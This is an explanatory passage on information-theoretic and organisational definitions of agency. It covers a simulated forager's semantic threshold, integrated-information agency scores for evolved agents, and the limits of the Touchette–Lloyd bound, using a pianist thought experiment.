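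### A threshold for foragers

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tested the idea on a simulated forager. The forager moves through a flat environment at constant speed, burns fuel, and dies when the fuel runs out. When food comes within its sensing radius R, it turns towards the food, and it collects any food within a smaller radius r. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime.

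The team scrambled the forager's information by making its turns inaccurate. At noise level η, the forager's heading is equally likely to fall anywhere within 180η degrees of the right direction. Each detection then supplies log₂(1/η) bits. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels.

Moderate noise had almost no effect on the expected lifetime, but the lifetime fell sharply beyond a critical level, which Sowinski and colleagues call the semantic threshold. This threshold follows from geometry. A forager that sets off towards food at distance R with an error of θ passes the food at a distance of R sin θ. It can still collect the food if this distance is no more than r, so it can miss food once the largest possible error exceeds arcsin(r/R).

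| Sensing radius as a multiple of collection radius | Largest harmless error | Information at the threshold, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30° | 2.58 |
| 4 | 14.5° | 3.64 |
| 10 | 5.7° | 4.97 |

The formula doesn't include the forager's speed or fuel consumption, and the threshold was the same at six different speeds. It also held for four ways of searching for food, including random walks and long straight runs.

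Above the threshold, more accurate turns still help a little because they shorten the forager's path. If food is at twice the collection radius, the threshold is 2.58 bits, and four bits leave an average detour of about 0.6 per cent of the distance to the food. Each further bit cuts the detour to roughly a quarter of its previous length. Since the detour never reaches zero, every bit would count as semantic under the strict definition. The threshold marks where more information stops making much difference, and the observer decides how much difference matters.

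A forager with a random sensor still finds some food by chance. Sowinski and colleagues derived its expected lifetime as T/(1 − v/v*), where T is how long its initial fuel would last, v is its speed, and v* is the speed at which it would find food by chance as fast as it burns fuel. At half that speed, its expected lifetime is 2T, and this grows without limit as v approaches v*. In such a rich environment, the sensor contributes nothing to survival, so the forager has no semantic information even if the sensor is perfect. This is another form of the blind baseline, and it means that the same forager, with the same rules of behaviour, counts as an agent where food is scarce but not where it is plentiful.

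The pianist has no semantic information either, because her world is fully predictable and there is nothing to scramble. Her plasticity and autonomy are zero, and her empowerment is positive. The person with the dice shows the same pattern in the same world, so none of the four measures distinguishes skill from chance when the environment is fully predictable.

### Definitions that start from the organism

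Some researchers think that agency depends on how a system is organised, and that counting bits misses it. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed three conditions in 2009, which Aguilera and colleagues summarise:

- **Individuality:** the system is an entity distinct from its environment.
- **Asymmetry:** the system is an active source of its interaction with the environment. This has nothing to do with the quantity D in the preprints on bi-predictability.
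- **Normativity:** the system regulates the interaction according to its own goals or norms.

The argument for this view is that the usual informational measures leave all three matters to the observer. The observer draws the boundary between X and A. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which side is active. It also can't show what would count as a failure. If an electrician reverses a thermostat's wiring so that it heats warm rooms and lets cold ones cool, the action carries as much information as before. The reversal matters only to the householder, whereas a bacterium that swims away from its food dies. Horibe and Suzuki note that bacteria normally swim towards sugars and amino acids but turn away at harmful concentrations. Whether sugar is good for a bacterium depends on the bacterium's own condition rather than on a designer's choice.

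Horibe and Suzuki also object to informational measures in general, because these describe relations between random variables that an observer has chosen. They would instead look for agency in the gap between the state that a system's own organisation anticipates and the state the system reaches. This gap can prompt the system to correct itself, but they don't provide a way to measure it.

Aguilera and colleagues start from the three conditions but object that a list of requirements can't show how much agency a system has. They also argue that the list requires an observer to identify the individual before asking how it interacts with its environment, even though the boundary between the two may shift during the interaction. They propose that a system has agency if it can alter its own coupling to the environment, sometimes forming a single unit with parts of the environment and sometimes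 closing itself off.

To measure this, they use integrated information, or Φ, which compares how strongly the present state of a set of parts constrains the set's past and future before and after the set is cut at its weakest point. Their model connects a sensor, a motor and an environment in a loop, and each takes one of two values. An extra connection runs from the motor back to the sensor. The whole loop has the highest Φ when this connection is weak. When it is strong, the sensor and motor alone have the highest Φ, and they hardly respond to the environment. At a strength of about 1.1, the highest Φ switches back and forth between the whole loop and the sensor-motor pair.

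The agency score is the average absolute difference between the two values of Φ, minus the absolute value of their average difference. If the value for the sensor and motor is always higher by 0.1, the score is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If it is higher by 0.1 half the time and lower by 0.1 the other half, the score is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1.

The team then used a genetic algorithm to evolve agents to stay in whichever of two squares was lit. The light moved at random about once every 32 steps. They repeated this at 36 strengths of connection between agent and environment and examined the 20 best agents at each. At most strengths, the majority had an agency score of zero, so an agent could be among the best without any agency in this sense. Around a strength of 1, most had positive scores. Aguilera and colleagues speculate that the task is possible at that strength but not trivial, because the agent has to filter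 a noisy signal.

The results don't yet make a strong case for the score. The first network has no task, goal or norm, but it scores above zero at the right connection strength. The proposal also shows how hard it is to avoid information theory. Φ is an informational measure, although it concerns cause and effect and not just correlation.

### Bounds as necessary conditions

Defenders of the bounds can reply that nobody offered them as a definition of agency. Researchers who use the Touchette–Lloyd theorem to study agents generally describe mutual information as necessary but not sufficient for a world model. On this view, the headphones and the thermostat do not count against the bounds, because other conditions would exclude them.

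This reply covers non-agents that have information, but not the pianist, who is an agent without any. The theorem shows only that if a system beats the blind baseline, its actions carry information. A task in which no system can beat the baseline therefore gives no evidence either way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's suggestion that a high level of semantic information is necessary for life faces a similar problem. A dormant seed in a freezer is alive, but over a year it would survive equally well in any other freezer. The suggestion is plausible only over a timescale that includes germination, when the seed must respond to water and warmth.

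An experimenter can handle the pianist's case by making her environment less predictable. Suppose that before each performance someone raises the pitch of an electronic keyboard by a whole number of semitones from zero to seven, each equally likely. She tries one key, hears the shift, and moves her hands so that the piece always sounds at its proper pitch. A fixed way of playing would leave the shift uncorrected, so the baseline is zero and her playing must carry three bits about the state of the keyboard. The player piano and the person with the dice both fail this test, but a machine with a microphone and an automatic transposer would pass it.
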